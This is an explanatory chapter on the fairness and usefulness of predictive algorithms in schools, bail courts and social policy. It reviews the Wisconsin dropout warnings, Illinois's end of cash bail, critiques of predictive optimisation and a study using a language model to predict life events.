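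In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) found that the state's Dropout Early Warning System ranked pupils well. Nearly 97% of those it labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those it labelled high risk. Its AUC was 0.80, higher than that of most of the courtroom tools described earlier.

To see whether the warnings helped, the researchers compared pupils just on either side of the cut-off for the high-risk label, who were almost alike except for the label. Those with the label were about five percentage points more likely to graduate on time, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 12 points, so the data are consistent with either a valuable programme or a useless one. The comparison also covers only 1,888 pupils near the cut-off, so it provides little evidence about those at much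 higher risk.

One possible reason for the weak result is that schools did not know what to do with the scores. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidance and did not systematically record what help pupils received. Experiments elsewhere were also disappointing. Perdomo and colleagues cite a randomised trial of warning systems at 73 Midwestern schools, in which chronic absence fell slightly within a year but suspensions and low grades did not.

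### Pupils or schools

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the available data and another only on data about schools, districts and their communities. For each model, they listed the 11% of pupils it rated least likely to graduate. On the first model's list, 61% of pupils graduated on time, compared with 68% on the second's.

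They argue that this gap hardly matters, because pupils on both lists have plenty of room to improve. If help raises every pupil's chance of graduating on time by five percentage points, then helping 4,400 pupils, 11% of the 40,000 in the test data, produces 220 extra graduates from either list. But if help instead enables one in eight of the pupils who would otherwise not graduate on time to do so, the individual list produces about 215 extra graduates and the school list about 176. The Wisconsin data cannot show which assumption is closer to the truth. The pupils on the school list had better attendance and test scores, so they might respond more readily to help.

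School-level information is more practical because a state can give smaller classes or better buildings to a school, but not to one pupil. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that working with whole schools or districts was "much more actionable". But a struggling pupil in a successful school gets low priority. About 10% of the pupils in the test data were not on the school list even though the individual model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating.

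The result also depends on Wisconsin's segregation, which concentrates high-risk pupils in a few poor urban districts. The researchers warn against applying it to places like New York City. Individual predictions may still help even where segregation is high, since *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025) found that, in a highly segregated area, targeting risky properties prevented more evictions than untargeted outreach.

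### Better predictions or more help

A more accurate model can direct scarce help better, but the gain is limited by how much help there is and how well it works. In a hypothetical school system, 100 of 1,000 pupils would drop out without counselling, and counsellors have time for 50. The 50 pupils the model ranks as most at risk include 30 of these 100, and the next 50 include 25. When these pupils get counselling, one in ten stays in school.

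| Change | Future dropouts reached | Extra graduates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 3 |
| Perfect predictions | 50 | 5 |
| Twice as many places, same model | 55 | 5.5 |
| Counselling twice as effective, same model | 30 | 6 |

In this example, even perfect prediction, which nobody can build, would achieve less than hiring more counsellors. With other numbers, prediction could achieve more, and a better model may cost much less than a counsellor. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) analyses this trade-off mathematically and concludes that prediction is not always the most important part of such a system.

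A list of people who need help can later be used for another purpose, as when Louisiana legislators turned TIGER into a bar to parole.

### Illinois without cash bail

On 18 September 2023 Illinois became the first American state to abolish cash bail completely, so judges there no longer decide how much a defendant must pay to go home. To hold someone whose charge allows detention, prosecutors must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the person is dangerous or likely to flee, and that no milder measure would be enough. Judges still have to predict what a defendant will do, but the defendant's savings no longer affect who is released before trial.

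Olson, Stemen and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrial Detention and Supervision Under the PFA*, report that jail populations fell in the first year by 14% in urban counties, including Cook County (which contains Chicago), and by 25% in rural ones. By July 2025 jail populations had risen again, and a few large counties held more people before trial than they had under cash bail. The Chicago Reporter (2026) gives an average of more than 5,800 people a day in Cook County's jail in early 2026, also more than under cash bail. The Coalition to End Money Bond, an advocacy group, reports in *It's Been Three Years Since the Pretrial Fairness Act Went Into Effect* (2026) that statewide pretrial jailing was still below its 2023 level in September 2026.

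The number of people under pretrial control, either in jail or under supervision, rose by 17% between July 2023 and July 2025. Olson and colleagues attribute much of this growth to a new state office, which brought supervision to counties that had never had it. Supervision is milder than jail, but it imposes rules that people can break. The law makes it hard to detain someone at the start of a case and much easier after a violation, and people who miss a hearing can be jailed for up to 30 days. Court staff and lawyers told the researchers that such violations were filling the jails, but the researchers had not yet confirmed this in court data.

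The Daily Herald reports that the overall failure-to-appear rate was lower in the law's first year than in the 12 months before, when it was 25.1%. For felonies that no longer allow detention, the rate rose slightly, from 28.1% to 31%. Courts now release some people they would once have held, and these people may always have been more likely to miss court, so the rise does not prove that anyone became less reliable.

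The evidence on new crime is weaker. CBS News' *Taking the pulse of no cash bail 2 years later* (2025) found that of more than 40,000 people released in Cook County, 17% faced a new non-violent charge and 1% a new violent one. CBS News compares the 1% with 3% in a study of the county's 2017 bail reform, but people released shortly before the count had had little time to face new charges. Tabor and Kapoor, who write for a think tank critical of the law, point to a rise in new charges in Cook County in *Three things to know three years later* (2026). More releases could produce more charges even if each person were no more likely to offend.

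Reported crime in Illinois fell by 11% between the first halves of 2023 and 2024, but it was also falling nationwide. Without a comparison group, nobody can say whether it would have fallen further under cash bail. Patrick Griffin, of the Loyola University centre evaluating the law that ended cash bail, concludes in *Front & Center Newsletter #11* (2025) that the law changed less than its supporters hoped or its opponents feared.

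### Studying judges and prosecutors

Most pretrial data describes defendants. *Studying Up* (Barabas, Doyle and colleagues, 2020) takes its title from anthropology's term for studying the powerful instead of the poor, and proposes that researchers on algorithmic fairness do the same. In bail cases, researchers would ask how judges and prosecutors use their discretion and which of their habits keep people in jail.

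Illinois shows why this is worth doing. In *Front & Center #7* (2024), Griffin reports that prosecutors asked for detention in 15% of eligible cases in one county and 95% in another. Different mixes of cases could explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it. Policy can also change within a county. Cook County's new chief prosecutor took office in December 2024. In her first calendar year, her office sought detention in more than half of common gun possession cases, more than double the rate in her predecessor's last year, according to The Chicago Reporter. A score built from a defendant's record would not reflect that change, even though the change could determine whether the defendant goes home.

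Studies of powerful people can be biased too. The Illinois Network for Pretrial Justice (2026), which campaigns against pretrial jailing, sent volunteers to 167 detention hearings at Cook County's main criminal courthouse in spring 2025. They found judges granted 74% of prosecutors' requests. Miller (2026), in *Isabel’s afternoon roundup*, quotes a Chicago Reader article that gives a figure of about two-thirds for the same two months, based on the prosecutor's own data. The volunteers saw only some hearings, so both figures could be right.

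Official records would settle such questions, but institutions have little reason to publish evidence against themselves. The Illinois law requires the state to release pretrial data. According to the Illinois Network for Pretrial Justice's *Accessing Pretrial Freedom*, campaigners sued in June 2026 because the state had not released the data more than four years after the deadline.

### Money and consent

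Bail reform can change pretrial detention a great deal or hardly at all. In Harris County, Texas, which reformed bail under the 2019 legal settlement, the share of people jailed before trial on misdemeanour charges fell from 60% in 2015 to 10% in 2024, according to a Duke University report summarised by the Pretrial Justice Institute (2025). In Connecticut, researchers found that pretrial detention rates were unchanged nine years after a bail reform (Whiting, 2026).

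Support also costs far more than texts. California allocates $70 million a year to pretrial services, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (2026). Unlike a model update, a reform also needs continuing political backing. In August 2025, the White House ordered a review of federal funding for places that had ended cash bail, and threatened to withdraw that funding.

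Even cheap reforms can be unpopular if people think defendants skip court on purpose. When Fishbane and colleagues asked members of the public how to reduce missed obligations, only 43% preferred reminders or clearer forms to tougher penalties for missed court dates, compared with an average of 65% for other lapses, such as unpaid bills and missed doctors' appointments. In another experiment, which gave people more background, 63% preferred reminders or clearer forms for missed court dates. Support rose to 82% when the researchers first asked people to think of one reason someone might miss court by accident.

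## Engineering problem or framing problem

New York City helped people attend court by making its summons form clearer, without using any prediction. A manufacturer made its widely used hospital algorithm much less biased by changing what it predicted. Researchers disagree about which of these cases is typical. Some think developers consider too little of the situation around a system to make it fair. Others think algorithms, whatever their faults, are easier to inspect and correct than people.

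### Three frames and five traps

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known version of the critics' argument. Computer scientists learn early to describe a system only by its inputs and outputs, a practice called abstraction. Selbst and colleagues distinguish three frames by how much the description includes.

In the algorithmic frame, a developer takes the data and labels as given and asks how well the model predicts the labels from the data. Nobody can define fairness at this level. In the data frame, the developer also questions the inputs and labels, for instance whether arrests measure crime equally well in two neighbourhoods. Much of the research on fair algorithms falls within this frame. The sociotechnical frame adds the people and institutions that act on the output, such as the judge who reads a score.

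Suppose a tool recommends jail for 200 of 1,000 defendants in each of two groups. Within the data frame, there is no disparity. But if judges reject 10% of those recommendations in group A and 40% in group B, and jail nobody else, they jail 180 people from A and 120 from B. A vendor's guarantee that the tool treats both groups equally would be accurate but would not prevent this disparity.

Selbst and colleagues call the mistakes that come from leaving out social context "traps".

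| Trap | The mistake | A case |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Leaving out part of the system that determines whether the result is fair | Virginia's judges departed from their sentencing tool in ways that gave Black people longer sentences |
| Portability | Reusing a method in a setting where its assumptions fail | PredPol applied an earthquake formula to crime, which has no seismographs |
| Formalism | Treating a mathematical definition as the whole meaning of fairness | One adjustment to a college's warning system met its target for men and women by predicting success for almost everybody |
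| Ripple effect | Ignoring how a tool changes the behaviour and values of the institution around it | Louisiana turned TIGER, a tool for assigning counselling and training, into a bar to parole |
| Solutionism | Overlooking the possibility that the best answer involves no technology | New York City's new summons form reduced missed court dates |

The formalism trap rests on a legal distinction that statistics about outcomes cannot capture. An employer who fires someone because of race breaks the law, while one who fires the same person for another reason may not, although the outcome is identical. In describing the ripple effect trap, Selbst and colleagues warned that after an election, a government might take a tool meant to reduce jailing and use it to keep people in jail. Louisiana did something very similar with TIGER five years later.

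These frames don't exactly match the distinction between engineering and framing problems. The hospital algorithm's wrong target was a framing problem, but the manufacturer could replace the target without leaving the data frame.

### Whether a tool can be fair

Selbst and colleagues also make the stronger claim that calling a tool fair is a category error, because fairness belongs to social and legal systems such as employment and criminal justice. TIGER is good evidence for this. A Louisiana prisoner with a moderate TIGER score could win parole in 2021 but could not even apply for it at the end of 2024, because the law had changed.

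In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2026) develops the claim by imagining that ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS. People could still object to jailing someone for a crime they have not committed, or to a score that defendants cannot understand or challenge. He also describes hiring tools that vendors advertise as having passed bias audits. Investigators found that one such tool, which analysed video interviews, scored the same video much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Such a tool could treat every racial group alike and still be useless for choosing employees.

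But a component can be defective even if the property that matters belongs to the whole system. A car's safety depends on its driver and the road, yet an engineer can say that its brakes are faulty. If face recognition wrongly rejects darker-skinned couriers more often, it puts them at a disadvantage under almost any employer, and better software reduces the harm. Narayanan accepts that a few cases are like this. Amazon scrapped a résumé screener after finding that it was biased by gender, and British police changed a risk tool that might have flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods.

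The category-error claim is therefore convincing only in a weaker form. Tests of a tool can reveal a defect, but passing them does not show that the decisions people make with it are fair. A gap in error rates alone does not prove a defect, since using a single threshold for everyone can produce such a gap.

### Substantive fairness

A tool that made no mistakes would end the conflict between the fairness measures in the COMPAS dispute, but Green (2022) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that it could still be unjust. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people in one group and 300 of 1,000 in another would commit a crime if released, and a court jails exactly those people. The scores are calibrated and both error rates are zero, but the court jails 200 more people from the first group. If discrimination helped create the conditions behind that group's higher crime rate, the court adds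 to the harm that discrimination has already done to the group.

Green calls the usual approach formal fairness, because it compares how a system treats people at the moment of decision. Substantive fairness also takes into account where the differences between groups came from and how the decision affects people afterwards. This leads Green to two kinds of reform. One reduces the differences before anyone reaches court, for instance through education, welfare and housing. The other makes the decision less harmful, by detaining fewer people or by responding to high risk with support. Green asks whether an algorithm could help only after considering these reforms. Green accepts that ordinary fairness measures are appropriate if the differences do not reflect a social hierarchy and the decision does not deepen one.

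The impossibility theorem still holds under Green's reforms, but the conflict between measures does less harm. Unequal false positive rates matter far less when a flag means an unnecessary text message than when it means jail.

The harder objection is that better schools may reduce crime in ten years, but a judge in New Jersey has 48 hours to decide whether to detain a man who has threatened his former partner. The former partner may belong to the same disadvantaged group as he does. Green replies that several places stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and reoffending did not rise. He also cites research in which detention reduced crime in the short term but increased it later, with no net effect. These findings are a good argument for releasing most defendants, but a much weaker one for releasing the man who made the threat, because his former partner is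 in danger in the short term.

### The case against predictive optimisation

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to a whole class of systems. They define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict individuals' futures and making decisions about them based on those predictions. The definition covers COMPAS but not PredPol, which directs patrols to places. Wang and colleagues collected 47 possible examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and chose eight with serious consequences, including tools for hiring, lending and child protection.

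They raise seven objections:

- An accurate prediction does not show which action would help.
- The target differs from what people care about.
- The people in the training data differ from the people the tool scores.
- Individual outcomes are hard to predict.
- Performance differs between groups in ways that better data cannot fix.
- People cannot effectively challenge their scores.
- People change their behaviour to get a better score.

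The third objection applies to the PSA. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data behind the tool, so courts that use a threshold suited to the original data detain too many people. Wang and colleagues illustrate the fourth objection with a tool that hundreds of American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool's developer reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but a later study found 0.63. The last objection helped defeat a proposal to allocate donated kidneys by how many years of life each patient would gain. Patients whose kidneys failed young would have been more likely to get a transplant, so the rule would have given people with kidney disease less reason to look after themselves.

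Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence for every objection in all eight cases. They conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers should have to show how they avoid these flaws before anyone uses the system. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they drop that phrase and say that predictive optimisation fails on its own terms. The evidence is uneven. For a life insurance tool, the evidence for all seven objections is partial or circumstantial.

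A bigger weakness is that human decision-makers share many of these flaws. Judges also see arrests rather than crimes, and the impossibility theorem applies to their estimates too. A tool can fall short of its developer's claims and still be better than the judge it advises. Wang and colleagues partly concede this when they write that a flawed system might be legitimate if every available alternative is worse. It would then be sensible to require developers to show that a tool improves on current practice. Even that is a demanding standard, and the PSA did not clearly meet it in its randomised trial.

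Wang and colleagues also reject an analogy that some economists use to defend prediction. A forecast is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella, because the umbrella does not affect the rain. They say they have found no social problem where a forecast is enough to choose the best action. Bail partly fits the analogy, since jail reliably prevents someone from fleeing. But a court that could also offer a ride to court or a reminder of the date needs to know who would respond to each. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* is about how to connect predictions with that kind of knowledge.

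### Why algorithms can expose discrimination

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues make the best case for the engineering side in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019). They imagine a woman who sues a property company for discriminating against female applicants. The company says it prefers people with more work experience, and her lawyers call this a pretext. The managers may lie about their reasons or not know them, so the court may never learn what they were.

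If the company had used an algorithm, the lawyers could demand the program, its training data and the outcome it was trained to predict. They could change an applicant's sex and see whether the score changed. Even if it did not, the program could still put women at a disadvantage because the company had trained it to predict sales in an employee's first year. If predicting sales over two years removed the disadvantage and cost the company little, the company would have trouble defending its choice of first-year sales. The same methods could show that a gap came from the inputs, or from something outside the company such as unequal schooling.

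Kleinberg and colleagues add that hiding race from a program can preserve a bias. If teachers write weaker references for Black pupils of equal ability, only a program with access to race can learn that those pupils do better at college than their references suggest, and adjust for it.

All of this requires access to companies' data and models. Kleinberg and colleagues want rules requiring companies to store both for inspection, and they warn that without such rules discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Northpointe did not disclose its formula to ProPublica, and Uber's drivers are still trying to learn how the company sets their pay. Even with access, no experiment on COMPAS will reveal the crimes that police missed.

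Mullainathan (2019), in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, compares two studies he co-wrote. In one, researchers answered job advertisements with invented résumés, and those with white-sounding names got 50% more calls for interviews. The work took months, and the result did not show which employers had discriminated. In the other, on the hospital algorithm, he and his colleagues measured the bias statistically and built a prototype that fixed it. He argues that software is much easier to change than people's minds. He adds that this depends on proper regulation, which the United States lacked, and that better algorithms would not remove deeper inequalities in society.

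He compares an algorithm that is unusually easy to fix with a human habit that is unusually hard to change. Amsterdam, by contrast, reweighted its welfare model and could not tell whether the live version was fair. Small changes also seem to have reduced some human discrimination, as when an online work platform replaced star ratings with thumbs and Uber showed drivers passengers' ratings more prominently. An institution can make changes like these to what people see or are asked without changing their minds.

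### When to stop widening the frame

Defenders of engineering also reply that the critics do not say how much context is enough. The hospital algorithm's bias came partly from Black patients' poorer access to care, which in turn has causes in income and housing. A critic can always point to an earlier cause and call the repair inadequate.

Selbst and colleagues recommend including at least one technical element and one social element, such as a regulation or an organisation. They admit that including everything would destroy the benefits of abstraction. Their recommendation gives developers a minimum but does not tell them how much more to include.

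A more useful rule would be to look for the narrowest change that ends a specific harm and that somebody has the authority to make. That change was a new target for the hospital algorithm, and it would be a new law for Calvin Alexander, the Louisiana prisoner who lost his parole hearing because of his score. The risk is that people keep making small changes and never address larger injustices. Many scholars believe that small improvements delay deeper reform, but Narayanan notes that this is hard to test.

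Software engineering and the human sciences still tend to define fairness differently. *Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) compared 45 literature reviews from software engineering with 25 articles from the human sciences. All 45 reviews defined fairness as an absence of discrimination in results, and 19 also treated it as a formal property of the system. The human-science articles put more weight on history and power. Some of that contrast comes from the selection criteria, which favoured human-science articles that criticise engineers' approaches.

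Some engineers have widened the frame themselves. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) studies networks and rankings, where one person's result depends on other people's. For example, an app that recommends routes could improve traffic overall while drawing customers away from one neighbourhood's shops. An engineer can include those shops in the model, but someone still has to decide how much passing trade they should have.

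### A middle position

*Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) accepts much of the criticism but argues that technical work can still support deeper reform. The group includes people from both camps. Barocas also co-wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, and his colleague Jon Kleinberg co-wrote *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. The paper describes four roles for computing.

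A fairness metric can help diagnose a problem. Microsoft and IBM, for instance, reported improving their face-analysis systems after an audit found unequal error rates. But people can also start treating the metric as the goal. American regulators consider it strong evidence of disparate impact when an employer selects one group at less than 80% of another group's rate, and some practitioners now enforce the 80% figure strictly while neglecting other kinds of discrimination.

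Computing acts as a formaliser because it requires people to state what they want. For example, the developer of a bail tool has to write down whether the tool predicts flight or any missed court hearing, so everyone can see the choice and argue about it.

Computing can also serve as a rebuttal, by showing what technology cannot do. Because of the impossibility theorem, for example, no vendor can now honestly promise a score that is fair by every measure. The remaining role is synecdoche, in which a part stands for the whole. ProPublica's investigation of one risk tool drew public attention to racial inequality in the courts more generally.

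Narayanan's essay contains a serious objection to the formaliser role. In 1959 the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials cannot rank values such as freedom and security in the abstract, and that they discover their preferences only by choosing between actual policies. If Lindblom is right, asking officials for a precise target at the start will produce arbitrary answers or leave the choice to programmers. Amsterdam chose a fairness measure for its welfare model and then found that meeting it made other gaps worse. Narayanan suggests setting goals while building the model, so that people can see what each choice would do. That would keep the benefit Abebe and colleagues describe, but it would take longer and give officials more chances to change their minds.

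### Why lives are hard to predict

Much of this debate took place when predictions about individuals were poor. The best-known test was the Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues ran in 2017. They gave researchers nearly 13,000 variables about more than 4,000 American families, covering each child's life from birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and eviction. The best predictions from the 160 teams explained only about a fifth of the variation in grades and material hardship and about a twentieth in the other outcomes, and a simple model with four variables did almost as well.

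Wang and colleagues give two reasons for results like these. Researchers see only part of a person's life, and some events, such as a crime committed on impulse, may be impossible to foresee. Researchers cannot tell from a low score which reason matters more. Ian Lundberg and colleagues looked for causes by interviewing 40 of the Fragile Families households. They concluded in 2024 that we should expect many life outcomes to remain hard to predict even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

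Language models offer a new test because they can use written histories and general knowledge about how lives tend to go. *The Book of Life approach* (2025) aims to combine the detail of individual life histories with the scale of large datasets. In *LifeSentence* (2026), Liu, Xi and colleagues adapted a language model with 24 billion parameters to data on about 65,000 people in a long-running German survey. They wrote each life as a series of events, such as finishing school, marrying or falling ill. They cut the series at a random point and had the model predict the next event and the person's age when it happened. The table compares the results with those of the best conventional method.

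| | Language model | Best conventional method |
|---|---|---|
| Correct event | 61.6% | 58.2% |
| Correct event and age | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Deaths correctly predicted as the next event | 29.8% | 10.3% |

The language model was only slightly better than the conventional method at predicting what would happen next, but much better at predicting when. If it had the event right, it also had the age right 57% of the time, compared with 26% for the conventional method. Some events are easy to predict. For example, people who start military service almost always finish it. The test is also quite different from the Fragile Families Challenge, which involved predicting specific outcomes six years ahead. The result shows that a language model can make better predictions from the same records, but not that courts could now predict rearrest accurately.

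The model's simulated lives also reproduced the pay gap between men and women and women's loss of income after having children, though nobody had programmed either pattern. This is useful to a sociologist, but a lender using such a model to judge a young woman's application could count an expected loss of income against her. Green worries about this kind of accurate but unjust prediction.

### What language models can and cannot settle

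More capable models could supply some of the context that older tools lack. In Harris County, the paperwork included reasons for magistrates' decisions that were missing from the court's data. A language model could read those reasons, and the program that masks police reports in California already reads similar documents. But the same text can reveal a person's race, and the New York bail study shows that extra information does not guarantee better decisions. A court would need to test a model that reads case files against one that does not.

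Better models might also help people challenge decisions. Narayanan describes a "street-level algorithm" that would explain a decision, correct wrong records, handle some appeals and pass unusual cases to a person. In August 2025 he thought such a system was not close. Language models have improved quickly since then, so parts of it may now be practical. If they are, the objection that meaningful appeals cost too much to offer is weaker. With such a system, the defendant who was in hospital on his court date could send in his discharge papers and have his record corrected the same day.

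Undetected crimes would still be missing from a model's data because no document records them. A model also cannot settle disputes about aims. Even if it had data on why every defendant had missed court and how long every Uber driver had waited, someone would have to decide whether a cancelled bus is an excuse and whether waiting counts as work. Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients objected to screening everyone, so a more accurate model would not have resolved its objection.

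Better predictions can still change which actions a given aim justifies. Narayanan cites a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people whether they would rather be the victim of certain crimes or spend various lengths of time in jail. From the answers, Stevenson and Mayson concluded that detention is justified only for someone who poses an extremely high risk of serious crime, and that no existing tool can identify such people. A much more accurate tool might identify a few. However accurate the tool, a court would still have to decide whether it may jail people for crimes they have not committed.
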